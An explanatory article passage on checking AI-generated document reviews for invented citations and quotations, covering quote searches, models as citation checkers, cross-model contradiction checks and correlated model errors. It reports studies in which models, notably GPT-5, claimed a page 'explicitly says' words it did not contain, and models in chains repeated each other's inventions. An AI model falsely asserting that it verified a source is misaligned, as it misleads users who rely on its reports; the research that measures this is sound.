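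Quoting the source makes a claim quick to check, but the claim can still be false. The testimonial that appears under several companies' names, for example, could be quoted accurately from every page.

### Using a model as the checker

Software cannot judge whether a source supports a claim, so the obvious next step is to ask a model. Apurv Verma tested this on American legal citations in *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026). Each model received a paragraph with one citation marked, along with the text of the cited page, or the whole ruling if the citation gave no page. It had to answer whether the source supported the paragraph, yes or no, and explain why.

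Verma made the false citations by altering real ones from court opinions and legal briefs, at three levels of difficulty:

- **Easy:** a citation to an unrelated case replaced the original.
- **Medium:** another case cited in the same document replaced it. This was possible only for the court opinions.
- **Hard:** the case stayed the same, but the page number changed.

The test covered thirteen models in fourteen configurations, because GPT-5.4 ran both with and without extended reasoning. They caught 93% to 100% of the easy errors and 74% to 93% of the medium ones, but only 37% to 61% of the hard ones in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. GPT-5.4 did better with extended reasoning but still missed 40% of the wrong pages in opinions and 18% in briefs.

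More capable models did not always catch more wrong pages. Claude Opus 4.6 caught the fewest in opinions and the second fewest in briefs, though it also raised the fewest false alarms in both. GPT-4o caught the most in opinions, at 60.6%, but flagged 34.9% of the valid citations.

Some of the altered citations may have been valid by chance, since the neighbouring page of a ruling can make the same point. Three legal analysts labelled samples of the citations, and their verdicts matched the expected ones 88% of the time for opinions and 84% for briefs. The true detection rates may therefore be somewhat higher than the reported ones. Newer models may do better.

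### The casino page

One of the hard examples concerns a ruling on investors who sued over Donald Trump's Taj Mahal casino. A later opinion cites it for the idea that a legal doctrine "merely reflects the unremarkable proposition that statements must be analyzed in context". Those words are on page 364 of the ruling. Verma changed the page number in the citation to 371 and gave GPT-5 the text of page 371, which describes the competition among casinos in Atlantic City.

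GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the case "explicitly says" that a court must consider "an alleged misrepresentation within the context in which it was communicated". Page 371 does not contain that sentence or anything like it.

For about two-thirds of the wrong-page citations that GPT-5 missed, it wrote that the page "expressly states" or "explicitly says" something that was not there. In one case, it wrote that the page "includes this exact language" about how agencies must justify their decisions, but the language was on a different page. A lawyer who read only GPT-5's explanations would think that it had found the passage.

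Verma calls this fabricated verification. Because the rulings are published, GPT-5 may have learned some of the wording in training and then attributed it to the text it was given. The study does not test this, but an experiment with made-up rulings could. The explanation makes little difference to the user, because the model still attributed words to a text that did not contain them.

### Telling the model to look for the words

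Many of the hard examples contain a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 wrongly accepted, the quoted words were not on the cited page, so a text search would have flagged the citation. Verma does not report how many valid citations the same search would have flagged, but brackets and scanning errors would probably have caused some false alarms.

Instead of adding a search, Verma changed the prompt. The new version told the models to check that any quoted words were on the page, to judge that page and not the case in general, and not to write "expressly states" unless the words were there. It also included an example of a related but wrong page. All fourteen configurations caught more wrong pages, and all of them flagged more valid citations. These are some of the results for court opinions:

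| Model | Wrong pages caught | Valid citations flagged | Wrong pages caught, new prompt | Valid citations flagged, new prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 60.6% | 34.9% | 77.5% | 49.3% |
| GPT-5 | 55.5% | 11.6% | 68.8% | 16.9% |
| GPT-5.4 with reasoning | 59.8% | 13.1% | 73.2% | 19.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 36.5% | 4.1% | 51.5% | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.2% | 11.9% | 77.9% | 36.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 56.3% | 11.0% | 67.7% | 13.7% |

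Verma concludes that the prompt made the models more sceptical in general, not better at telling good citations from bad. That fits Gemini 2.5 Flash but seems too harsh a judgment of Opus 4.6, whose error detection rate rose by 15 percentage points while its false alarm rate rose by one.

Even so, a checker can raise many false alarms when most citations are valid. Suppose an opinion has 100 citations and five give the wrong page. At GPT-5's original rates, the checker would flag about three of the five, plus 11 valid citations. With the new prompt, it would still flag about three of the wrong ones, but the number of valid citations flagged would rise to 16.

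Even when the new prompt explicitly told it to look for the quoted words, GPT-5 still missed 31% of the wrong pages in opinions, so a model with that instruction does not work like a text search. The instruction also explains only part of the gain, because detection improved by 14.1 points for citations with a quotation and by 10.5 points for those without.

### Dividing the work

A model that checks quotations can invent one itself, so the check for whether a section exists or a sentence is on a page should be left to software, which can do both easily. The model should then judge whether the passage the software found supports the statement. Duran and colleagues follow this rule strictly: "No model is asked whether a quote is on the page".

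The checker's own quotations need checking too. In Duran and colleagues' system, the model that reads the whole page must quote a sentence from it as proof, and software rejects the claim if that sentence is not on the page. If the software in *OpenNovelty* cannot verify the quoted evidence, the system withdraws any verdict that an earlier paper undermines a claim of originality. Either rule would have exposed GPT-5's sentence about misrepresentation, because a search of page 371 would not have found it.

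Judging whether the evidence supports a claim remains the weak part. Duran and colleagues traced 6,428 proposed claims through their system. The software checks rejected 78 incorrect claims and 16 correct ones. A later stage, in which five calls to a model voted on whether the evidence was good enough, rejected 1,212 incorrect claims and 1,106 correct ones. These counts are approximate because models also judged which claims were correct in nearly all cases, but almost half of the claims rejected by the vote appear to have been correct.

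One reason is that the voting model received at most 6,000 characters around each quotation. If a page showed customers' logos under the heading "Trusted by", for instance, the heading could fall outside that text. The same problem arises with a contract when a definition in Section 1 changes the meaning of a clause in Section 12. The checking model therefore needs the surrounding text and any definitions as well as the quoted sentence, and a person should read the passages it flags before deleting anything.

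These checks cannot detect a false claim that something is missing from a document. To refute the claim that the policy names nobody who can place a legal hold, a person or another model has to reread the policy and find the General Counsel in Appendix A.

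## Comparing several models to find contradictions

A second model may find what the first one overlooked. Suppose one review of the made-up policy states that it names nobody who can place a legal hold, and another states that Appendix A gives the General Counsel that authority. At least one review is wrong, and a reader can start by checking Appendix A. A cross-model contradiction check is a systematic way to find such conflicts.

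### The procedure

The check has five steps:

1. Give each model the same file and the same instructions, in a new conversation that contains no other model's output.
2. Split each review into single statements, each of which could be true or false by itself.
3. Match statements about the same point, and record whether each of the other reviews agrees, contradicts the statement or does not cover it.
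4. Put a neutral question about each disputed point to every model, again in a new conversation with the file.
5. Open the document and settle the point from its text.

The conversations have to be separate because a model that has another review in its context may repeat that review's claims. Keeping the text that each model received also helps, because two models can contradict each other without either misreading anything if the software extracted the file differently for each.

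Splitting sentences into single claims matters because a sentence can be partly right. "Staff must report a suspected breach to the security officer immediately" makes claims about who reports, to whom and how soon, and only the last is wrong, since the policy allows 24 hours. Someone comparing whole paragraphs could easily think this agrees with a review that gives the correct limit. Gupta and colleagues propose checking single facts by asking questions about the key facts in a generated text, then comparing the answers within one model and across models.

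The matching in the third step has to be based on meaning. In *From API to Action*, Young, Fonseca and Poston (2026) had four models extract details of brain stimulation from 67 clinical trial registrations. When software compared the answers word for word, pairs of models agreed on the target brain area only 48.6% of the time. Comparing by meaning raised agreement to 97.0%, so almost all the apparent disagreements were differences in wording.

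Another model usually compares the texts, and it needs a way to record that a text doesn't cover a point. In *Zero-knowledge LLM hallucination detection and mitigation through fine-grained cross-model consistency* (2025), the judging model receives one passage of a response and a reference text, and must answer "yes", "no" or "neutral" on whether the passage complies with the reference. Without "neutral", the judge might count a passage as contradicted merely because the reference is about something else.

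The wording of the question in the fourth step matters too. Suppose one review cites Appendix C and the others never mention it. "What does Appendix C say?" is a bad question because it assumes the appendix exists. "Does the policy have an Appendix C?" is better, but it has only two possible answers, so any two models that get it wrong will agree. "List the appendices and copy the first sentence of each" gives no hint of the expected answer, lets wrong answers differ, and produces text someone can search for in the policy.

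A majority vote is a poor substitute for the last step. If two of three models overlook a provision in Appendix A, the vote will be two to one that it is absent. But if the third model quotes "The General Counsel places and lifts legal holds" and a search finds that sentence in the file, the quotation proves that the provision is there, however many models missed it.

### Points that only one model makes

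A review that omits a point does not contradict it. The prompt may have limited the number of comments, as it did for Kim and colleagues' AI reviewers, or the model may have ranked other problems higher. Flagging every point that only one model makes would produce many false alarms, some of them on the most useful comments in the review.

Kim and colleagues measured how much reviewers overlap by pairing every criticism in one review with every criticism in another review of the same paper. GPT-5.4 judged whether both criticisms in a pair identified the same problem in the same part of the paper. Its judgments agreed with human labels on 92.7% of 164 pairs, and the researchers corrected the results for its error rates. For two AI reviewers, 20.9% of the pairs matched.

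A match rate of 20.9% among pairs of points is consistent with models often making the same points. Two reviews with four points each form 16 pairs. If every point in one has exactly one counterpart in the other, only four pairs match, which is 25%. The AI reviews averaged 4.2 points, so complete overlap of this kind would give about 24%, not far above 20.9%.

The number of points per review also affects the comparison with people. Only 3.4% of pairs of points from two human reviewers matched, about a sixth of the AI figure. But human reviews averaged 8.8 points, so even complete overlap would give about 11%. As a share of the maximum possible for each group, the AI reviewers' overlap was roughly three times the humans', rather than six times.

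Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers often make the same points. In Kim and colleagues' study, scientists complained of redundancy among the three AI reviews in 28 comments. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* compared models' and experts' answers to set questions about 24 cancer research papers, and found that the models agreed with each other significantly more than the experts did. However, the models included two from OpenAI and two from Google, and models from the same company may be especially alike.

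None of this shows whether a point that only one model makes is less likely to be right. The best available evidence is indirect. Kim and colleagues found that scientists accepted AI criticisms that no human had raised almost as often as those that a human had also raised. This suggests that a criticism should not be deleted merely because no other model raised it.

The neutral question avoids the problem by having every model list the appendices. A list without Appendix C does contradict the first review. Another option is to give all the models a fixed set of questions from the start, so that each must answer on every point, but the comparison then covers only the points that the questions' writer thought of.

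### From repeated answers to a second model

Comparing models grew out of self-consistency checks such as SelfCheckGPT (2023). SAC3, also from 2023, added reworded questions and a second model's answers.

Xue, Greenewald and colleagues (2025), in *Verify when Uncertain*, put both kinds of check in the same mathematical form. They ask a model the same question ten times, with a setting that makes the answers vary. A small language model then gives each pair of answers a score *E* between 0 and 1 for how strongly one implies the other. The inconsistency of the first model's answers, *a*, is

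*D*(self) = 1 − the average of *E* over all pairs of answers *a*

To compare it with a second model, they ask that model the same question ten times and pair its answers, *b*, with those of the first:

*D*(cross) = 1 − the average of *E* over all pairs of one answer *a* and one answer *b*

Suppose the first model answers all ten times that the policy has an Appendix C, and the second answers all ten times that it has only Appendix A. *D*(self) is then close to 0, which looks reliable, while *D*(cross) is close to 1. The self-consistency check misses the invented appendix because the first model repeats it every time.

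Self-consistency is weak at catching such stable errors. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) used questions that a small Llama model could get wrong even when it could answer correctly about each fact involved. On those questions, SelfCheckGPT scored 0.593 at separating wrong answers from right ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. According to the paper, the wrong answers are often confident, so repeated answers seldom differ. In their survey *Large Language Models Hallucination*, Alansari and Luqman (2025) also conclude that self-consistency methods struggle with subtle factual errors.

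Xue and colleagues tested whether better formulas could fix this. They trained a neural network to predict errors from scores comparing one model's answers with each other, to estimate the best result any formula using those scores could achieve. Existing methods were already close to this limit. Adding a second model's answers raised it, in some cases even when the second model was weaker.

Asking a second model everything is expensive, so they propose two stages:

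1. Compute *D*(self). If it is very low, accept the answer, and if it is very high, flag it.
2. If it falls in between, put the question to the second model, compute *D*(cross), and flag the answer if that is high.

The tests used short factual questions and 20 pairings of older models, such as Llama 2 and Llama 3. With Llama 3 70B as the second model, the largest average improvement was 0.07 to 0.10 on the same 0.5-to-1 scale. Keeping 95% of that improvement meant calling the second model for 72% to 86.5% of the questions, depending on the question set, which saved only 13.5% to 28% of the calls. A user content with 70% of the improvement could skip more than half of the calls.

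The first stage is also the method's weak point for document review. In the Appendix C example, *D*(self) is so low that the program accepts the answer without querying the second model. Someone reviewing a contract would do better to check every serious statement with a second model, however stable the first model's answers are. Choosing the method's thresholds also requires a set of questions with known answers, which a person with a single contract is unlikely to have.

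### References that several models give

The most striking evidence for comparing models comes from references that models cited from memory. In *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, Naser (2026) asked ten models from six developers for important papers on about 100 topics in engineering, climate science, biomedicine and AI. The models had no web search and produced 69,557 references, which software looked up in three bibliographic databases.

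| Who gave the title | Share that matched a real publication |
|---|---|
| One model only | 16.5% |
| Two models | 87.4% |
| Three or more models | 95.6% |
| One model, in one of three attempts | 28.6% |
| One model, in two or three attempts | 88.9% |

Naser's explanation is that real references, unlike invented ones, appear in the training data. A well-known paper's title appears in many documents that different developers use for training, so several models can reproduce it. An invented title is one of a vast number of plausible combinations of words. If two models each picked at random from just 1,000 equally plausible titles, they would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of picking the same one.

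In the last row of the table, asking one model again worked about as well as asking a second one, which complicates the case for using several models. The comparison is rough because the percentages come from different sets of titles, but it suggests that inventions of this kind vary from one attempt to the next. Self-consistency can catch those, while a second model matters more for inventions that the first model repeats.

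The 16.5% figure also makes titles given by only one model look less reliable than they are. If a model gets a word wrong in a real title, the altered title will probably count as one that no other model gave, and it may also fail to match the databases. More than half of the unmatched references (58.3%) fell just short of the threshold for a match. When a model with web search checked 75 references in that range, it judged 71 to be real.

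Models are also more likely to agree on famous papers. The real papers they cited typically had hundreds of citations, compared with 50 to 100 for a typical paper in these fields. A user who kept only the references that several models gave would therefore lose many real but obscure ones.

The choice of models also affects how strongly their agreement counts as evidence. For most pairs, 15% to 25% of the distinct titles came from both models. For GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, which come from the same developer, the figure was 54%. Much of that overlap consists of real papers, because both models were relatively accurate, but the overlap is still a reason to compare models from different companies. Naser left out the largest models, so the percentages may not apply to them.

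Models may invent more similar details when they review the same document. A model inventing a paper can choose from many plausible titles, but one that invents another appendix for a contract with Appendices A and B will probably call it Appendix C. Two models may also fill a gap with the same standard clause, such as 30 days' notice, because they were trained on similar contracts. A false premise in the user's question, or a page lost during text extraction, can lead all the models to make the same error.

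Agreement between models about a document they were all given is therefore weaker evidence of truth than agreement about a title they remember. A contradiction is equally informative in both cases, because at least one of the statements must be wrong.

### What two independent checkers would catch

A hypothetical example shows how much a second model could add. Suppose a review has 100 citations, four of them invented, and two models separately check whether each citation is real. Each model wrongly confirms 10% of the invented citations and wrongly rejects 5% of the real ones. Assume for now that their errors are independent, so a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by the other any more likely.

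A single checker flags an average of 3.6 of the four invented citations (90%) and 4.8 of the 96 real ones (5%), so only 3.6 of its 8.4 flags, or 43%, are correct.

With two checkers, the user can flag a citation only when both reject it, or whenever at least one does. Requiring both flags an invented citation with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and a real one with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Requiring only one raises these probabilities to 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.99 and 1 − 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.0975.

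| Rule for flagging | Invented citations flagged (of 4) | Real citations flagged (of 96) | Share of inventions caught | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The only checker denies it | 3.60 | 4.80 | 90% | 43% |
| Both checkers deny it | 3.24 | 0.24 | 81% | 93% |
| Either checker denies it | 3.96 | 9.36 | 99% | 30% |

The better rule depends on what happens to a flagged citation. If a person will look it up in the document, flagging on either denial makes sense, because it misses an invention only about once in 25 such reviews, though most of its roughly 13 flags are false alarms. If software will delete flagged comments, requiring both denials is safer, though about three inventions will get through in every four reviews.

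Flags also become less reliable as invented citations become rarer. If only one of the 100 citations is invented, the share of flags that are correct drops to 15% with one checker, 77% when two checkers must both deny a citation to flag it, and 9% when a denial from either is enough. A checker that works well on a model that often invents citations can therefore produce mostly false alarms on one that rarely does.

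Assuming that the two checkers make errors independently is optimistic, because both may misread the same badly scanned page. If the second checker always gave the same answer as the first, both two-checker rules would produce the same results as one checker. Real pairs of models will fall between independence and complete agreement, depending on how often they make the same mistake.

### Tests on supplied documents

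No published study appears to have tested the whole procedure on ordinary document reviews and counted the invented sections or quotations it exposed. The closest tests come from medical research, where several models have extracted data from the same papers. Every model answers the same set of questions, so these tests avoid the problem of points that only one model makes.

*Automated data extraction for systematic reviews* (Vivekanantha, Kahlon and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro on eight papers about repeat knee surgery in young people. Each model filled in 48 fields per paper without access to the other's answers. A surgical resident then graded the answers against data that people had extracted. Both models were fully correct on 315 of the 384 fields. The rest mostly involved answers that were only partly correct, often because they left out a minor detail.

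At least one model was plainly wrong in 31 fields. In 16 of those, the other model's answer was correct or partly correct, so a comparison would have exposed a conflict. In the other 15, both models were wrong, and a comparison would have helped only if their wrong answers differed. Comparing the models would therefore have caught between about half and all of the 31 fields. Running both models cost $3.22 in total.

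The paper's main result is that at least one model was fully correct in 95.1% of the fields. But its breakdown adds up to only 339 fields, or 88.3%, which suggests that one model is right where the other is wrong less often than the main result implies.

A larger study, *How Often Do Large Language Models Agree with Each Other* by Sanlier, Sulaimanov and colleagues (2026), compared GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and Perplexity's Sonar Pro. The models extracted 22 items from each of 91 papers on AI in brain imaging. All four gave the same answer for 910 of the 1,994 items analyzed, and 95.3% of those answers matched the experts' data, allowing for differences in wording. Comparing the models could not have exposed the other 43 answers as errors, because all four models made the same mistake.

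A rule that flagged every item without a unanimous answer would have sent the other 1,084 items, more than half, to a person. Many of these would have been false alarms caused by differences in wording. The software standardised abbreviations and number formats before comparing the answers, but it did not compare their meanings. All four answers counted as different on 345 items, but on 332 of those at least one answer had the same meaning as the experts' answer.

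Agreement was also less reliable on harder questions. When the researchers required an exact match with the experts' answer, unanimous answers were right 96.6% of the time on the simplest items but only 8 times out of 21 on the most complex. Exact matching understates accuracy, but the gap is large. The fact that several models agree on a paper's simple details is therefore little reason to trust them when they agree on its methods.

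The analysis left out eight items for which all four models answered "not reported". It therefore provides no evidence about cases where every model overlooks the same passage, which matter for document review.

*Beyond human gold standards*, which combined eight language models' answers about research abstracts, also found that as more models were required to agree, the accuracy of the agreed answers approached 100%, but fewer abstracts had an agreed answer. Someone using such a system on a contract would still have to read the difficult clauses.

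These studies support comparing models to decide which answers a person should check first. They provide much less evidence about detecting invented content, because their questions concern things that research papers normally report, such as the number of patients. Researchers could test this directly using the reviews that Kim and colleagues have released, which were written by three models. They could find the invented quotations with a text search, then ask the other two models a neutral question about each one. The answers would show how many inventions a comparison catches, and asking the same questions about real quotations would give the rate of false alarms.

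### What a comparison adds to a text search

A second model adds almost nothing when the quotation comes from a searchable file. If each of the 100 citations in the example quoted the same contract, ordinary software could search for all 100 quotations in seconds and find every invented one. The two models would take longer, cost more and raise false alarms.

The five errors in the made-up policy review show where a comparison is more useful:

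| Error in the review | Searching the policy | Comparing with another model's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Appendix C sets fines (fabrication) | Caught, from the list of headings | Caught if the other model lists the appendices correctly |
| "Immediately" added to the breach rule (misquotation) | Caught | Caught if the other model reports the 24-hour limit |
| Export rule placed in Section 2 (wrong locator) | Caught | Caught if the other model cites Section 4 |
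| "Biennially" taken to mean twice a year (misreading) | Missed | Caught if the other model reports a review every two years |
| Nobody named to place legal holds (false absence) | Missed | Caught if the other model finds the General Counsel |

Both errors that a search misses concern the document's meaning, as does much of an ordinary review. A comment such as "the policy lets managers export records freely" has no quotation to look up and may have no section number. If another model reports that managers need approval from the compliance team, the conflict gives the user a reason to check Section 4, where the answer takes a few seconds to read.

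Comparing models can also reveal a badly extracted file, if the models receive it in different forms. If the extraction lost a scanned Appendix C, a model given page images will list the appendix, while one given the extracted text will not. The conflict gives the user a reason to open the original PDF. If both models had received the same faulty text, they would probably have agreed that there was no Appendix C.

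The third use is for sources that the user cannot search, such as a book that is not online or a journal behind a paywall. Naser's results apply fairly directly to this use, because the models are citing from memory. If three models from different companies independently give the same reference, it is probably real, so a user with limited time should first check the references that only one model gave. Agreement on a title doesn't establish what the work contains, so anyone who plans to quote it needs to get a copy.

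## How often models make the same mistake

The two-checker calculation assumed that a mistake by one model doesn't make a mistake by the other more likely. Sánchez could test this assumption in the study of financial questions described earlier, because six models from different companies answered the same questions. The models tended to fail on the same questions, but the strength of this pattern depended heavily on how the answers were graded.

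### Six models and one folder of documents

The folder held made-up financial documents, such as credit memos, committee minutes and investment mandates. Models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Alibaba and Zhipu searched it and answered 41 questions, three times each. A model passed a question if at least two of its three answers were correct. The figures below come from the harder version of the test, in which the useful files were mixed with irrelevant ones.

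For each of the 15 pairs of models, Sánchez calculated the correlation between their passes and failures. A correlation of 1 means that the two models fail exactly the same questions, while 0 means that knowing whether one failed a question does not help predict whether the other did. The share of errors that two models have in common also depends on how often each one fails, so a correlation of 0.43 does not mean that they share 43% of their errors.

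Under the original grading, the average correlation was 0.43, and 47% of the questions that at least one of the six models failed were failed by four or more. Under a revised grading, the correlation fell to 0.21 and the share to 14%.

The original software checked whether the model's answer contained the expected answer or a listed alternative. It rejected correct answers in forms that were not on the list, such as "$8.4M" for "$8.4 million" or a stock ticker for a company's legal name. If four models all write "$8.4M", the software records four failures on one question, and the models falsely appear to share a weakness. The grading rule for one question also required a detail that the question didn't ask for. Three models sometimes included the detail, while the other three scored zero and so appeared to fail together.

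The revised grading also contains errors. It relied on an automated review, and when Sánchez checked 34 of the answers that the review had changed from wrong to correct, four of the changes were unjustified. The paper therefore concludes only that the models' results are positively correlated, which holds under both gradings. Neither 0.43 nor 0.21 is a reliable measure of the correlation's strength.

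### The two checkers again

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula needed to redo the earlier example. Suppose two models wrongly accept shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ of the false claims, and *r* is the correlation between their errors. Then

share accepted by both = *p*₁*p*₂ + *r* × √(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)) × √(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

The first term is the overlap that independent errors would produce, and the second is the extra overlap from correlation. In the example, each checker wrongly confirmed 10% of the invented citations. With a correlation of 0.43, both confirm 0.01 + 0.43 × 0.09 = 0.0487 of them, or about 4.9% instead of 1%. So when one checker confirms an invented citation, the other confirms it too about 49% of the time, compared with 10% if their errors were independent.

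The same formula applies to the real citations, 5% of which each checker wrongly rejected. Both now reject 2.3% of them instead of 0.25%. For a review with four invented citations and 96 real ones, the results are:

| Rule for flagging | Correlation | Invented citations flagged (of 4) | Real citations flagged (of 96) | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both checkers deny it | 0 | 3.24 | 0.24 | 93% |
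| Both checkers deny it | 0.21 | 3.32 | 1.20 | 73% |
| Both checkers deny it | 0.43 | 3.39 | 2.20 | 61% |
| Either checker denies it | 0 | 3.96 | 9.36 | 30% |
| Either checker denies it | 0.21 | 3.88 | 8.40 | 32% |
| Either checker denies it | 0.43 | 3.81 | 7.40 | 34% |

Correlated errors do the most harm to the rule that seemed safe enough for automatic deletion, which is to delete every comment that both checkers deny. With correlated errors, this rule deletes about two sound comments per review, compared with one every four reviews if the checkers were independent. Correlation does less harm to the rule of flagging a comment when either checker denies it. That rule misses an invention about once in five reviews, up from once in 25 with independent checkers, but it raises slightly fewer false alarms because the checkers' false alarms overlap.

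These numbers are only an illustration. Sánchez measured the correlation on answers to financial questions, and nobody has shown that it is the same for verdicts on invented quotations. The example also uses one correlation for two kinds of error, accepting an invented citation and rejecting a real one.

### Correlations in other tasks

Other researchers have found similar correlations in tasks closer to checking a document. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven companies read pairs of short texts and decide whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. This is much like deciding whether a passage supports a claim. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39 in the main test of 1,000 pairs.

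Kohli converts this into a number of independent votes with a formula from survey statistics, in which *k* is the number of judges and *r* the average correlation:

effective votes = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

For nine judges, that is 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. Adding judges can't raise the result above 1/*r*, which is about 2.6. All nine agreed on 319 of the pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been unanimously wrong about 0.02% of the time.

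Some of those wrong verdicts may be defensible, because the correct answer was whatever most of 100 people had chosen, and Kohli deliberately included many pairs that had divided them. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on the pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, so ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

Scarinci, Negri and colleagues (2026) got more encouraging results from a simpler task in *SynthAVE*. Seven models, each with three different prompts, checked whether product descriptions supported a stated detail such as a colour, answering "correct", "incorrect" or "unknown" (if the description didn't mention it). The average error correlation was 0.36, so the 21 combinations were worth about 2.6 independent votes. An expert rechecked 100 unanimous verdicts and found no errors. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the sample included only verdicts that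 also matched the dataset's original label, and a true error rate of up to about 3% could still produce no errors in 100. The result still suggests that unanimous verdicts are more reliable for a plain fact in a short text than for a judgement about what one sentence implies.

The expert also rechecked 300 verdicts on which the models had disagreed, and overturned 12. Across the two samples, the expert overturned 5.0% of "unknown" verdicts, 2.2% of "correct" verdicts and no "incorrect" verdicts. A majority of the models therefore sometimes agreed that something was absent when it was present.

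Adding more models doesn't eliminate shared mistakes. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gave 330 mathematics problems to 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 models failed on the same 17 problems (5.2%). A calculation from the correlations between pairs of models predicted only 2.3%, so pairwise figures can understate how often a large group fails together. The size of the gap is uncertain because it rests on only 17 problems, and any problem with a faulty answer key would have counted as a failure for every model.

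### When the wrong answers match

Two models can get the same question wrong and still disagree. If a contract specifies 45 days' notice and the models answer 30 and 60, comparing their answers exposes the error. The comparison misses the error only if both models give the same wrong number, so how often their wrong answers match matters more for this check than how often both are wrong.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same mistake in two public collections of multiple-choice results. In one, with 71 models and three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random choice. In the other, with 349 models and usually nine wrong options, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random choice. More accurate models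 shared wrong answers more often, even when they came from different companies, so better models may make fewer errors, but those that remain may be harder to detect by comparing models.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) reports similar results for somewhat newer models, from a small test comparing GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option on 10 of 14 questions, about twice as often as their general preferences for certain options would predict. GPT-4.1 matched Claude Haiku 4.5 on 10 of 15 such questions and Claude Opus 4.7 on 6 of 12, though the Opus result could be chance. The models usually repeated these wrong answers when asked again, so a self-consistency check would have missed many of them too.

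Models sometimes make the same mistake because they rely on the same convention. *LLMs as a Jury* (2026) examines the six problems, out of 198 in science, on which a whole panel of models agreed on a wrong answer. It discounts two of them and traces the other four to assumptions the models shared, such as the usual way of reporting a chemical quantity. Many contract terms could cause similar errors. If a contract defines "business day" to include Saturdays, several models could apply the usual meaning and calculate the same wrong deadline.

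Multiple-choice tests probably overstate how often models make the same mistake when inventing some kinds of material, because the tests offer so few wrong answers. Naser found that models inventing article titles from memory rarely produce the same one.

### How an invention spreads

All these correlations arose without the models reading each other's answers. When models do read them, one can treat another's invention as evidence. *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Jamshidi, 2026) describes the process as a series of rounds. In each round, every model receives what its neighbours in a network wrote in the previous round. A false claim from one model therefore enters a second model's context as ordinary text. If the second model repeats it, a third receives the claim from two apparent sources, although both go back to a single invention.

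In a mathematical account, Jamshidi makes the plausible assumption that a model is more likely to adopt a claim that comes with high confidence or from a well-connected neighbour, and less likely to adopt one from a neighbour whose answers differ from its own.

In the experiment, six models ran for five rounds on 1,317 general-knowledge questions. Without any defence, 11.8% of the models' claims were hallucinations. The paper measures how false claims spread with a reproduction number, as in the study of epidemics. The number is above 1 when a false claim keeps spreading and below 1 when it dies out. It was 1.08 overall and 1.21 in networks where a few models had most of the connections. Many review systems are networks of this kind, with one model collecting and merging the others' comments.

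Jamshidi then added a four-part defence: checking claims against outside evidence, giving less weight to unreliable models, limiting the exchange between models, and isolating the worst ones. With all four in place, hallucinations fell to 7.2% of claims and the reproduction number to 0.81. A separate measure of how much the exchange amplified hallucinations fell from 1.34 to 1.08.

The questions came without a document, so the rates may not apply to contract review, but the mechanism does. Suppose the first review of the made-up policy says that Appendix C sets fines, and a user asks a second model to improve that review. The second model may write that the fines in Appendix C seem high. The two reviews now agree, but the second review adds no evidence that the appendix exists.

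A developer who runs debates between models from different companies, and checked 41 of the debates by hand, described a similar chain. One model cited a Council of Europe report that did not exist, a second treated it as established, and a third did arithmetic on its figures. This is an anecdote, so it can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

### Disagreement without error

Models can also contradict each other when neither has made a clear mistake. For Lenz's *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026), a fact-checking platform gave 1,000 claims from its users to five leading models, including Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Each model could search the web and had to rate each claim "True", "Mostly True", "Mixed", "Mostly False" or "False". All five models agreed on only 37% of the 997 claims that received a usable verdict from every model.

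Most of the differences were small. On 40% of the claims, the most different verdicts were one step apart on the scale, such as "True" and "Mostly True". On 23% they were at least two steps apart, and on 34 claims (3%) one model chose "True" and another chose "False".

The study had no correct answers to compare with the verdicts. Lenz argues that at least one model must still have been wrong on the 63% of claims where the models disagreed, because only one verdict can be the best for each claim. That reasoning works when models split between "True" and "False", but it is too strict for neighbouring verdicts. A claim that is accurate apart from a rounded number could reasonably get either "True" or "Mostly True". The results fit this explanation. When most of the models chose "True", all five agreed 54% of the time, but when most chose "Mostly True", all five agreed only 5% of the time.

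The models also ran their own web searches, so some of them may have had different evidence. Models that review the same file have the same evidence, but they can still disagree about whether a risk is "high" or "moderate". Someone comparing their reviews should ignore small differences in ratings and concentrate on statements they can check against the document, such as the number of hours allowed for reporting a breach.

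A disagreement can also reveal an ambiguity in the document. The made-up policy requires the company to delete records within 90 days of account closure "unless a legal hold applies". If a hold ends on day 120, one model might conclude that the company must delete the records immediately, and another that the policy sets no deadline. Both readings fit the sentence. Counting this disagreement as a model's error would be a false alarm, but the policy's author would probably want to know about the ambiguity.

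The models' stated confidence somewhat helps predict such disputes, but it doesn't show which model is right. When all five models rated their confidence 9 or 10 out of 10, their verdicts were two or more steps apart on only 3% of claims. When at least one model gave a rating of 6 or less, they were that far apart on 54% of claims.

### Ways to reduce shared mistakes

The usual remedy is to use models from different developers, which helps a little. Kim, Garg and colleagues found that two models from the same company matched on wrong answers more often than two from different companies, by about 7 percentage points in one collection and 2 in the other. In a test of 15 models on general questions, Chen found an average correlation of 0.53 within a company's models and 0.46 between companies. Scarinci and colleagues found that a panel of three different models with one prompt each was 91.8%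 accurate, compared with 89.9% for one model with three prompts.

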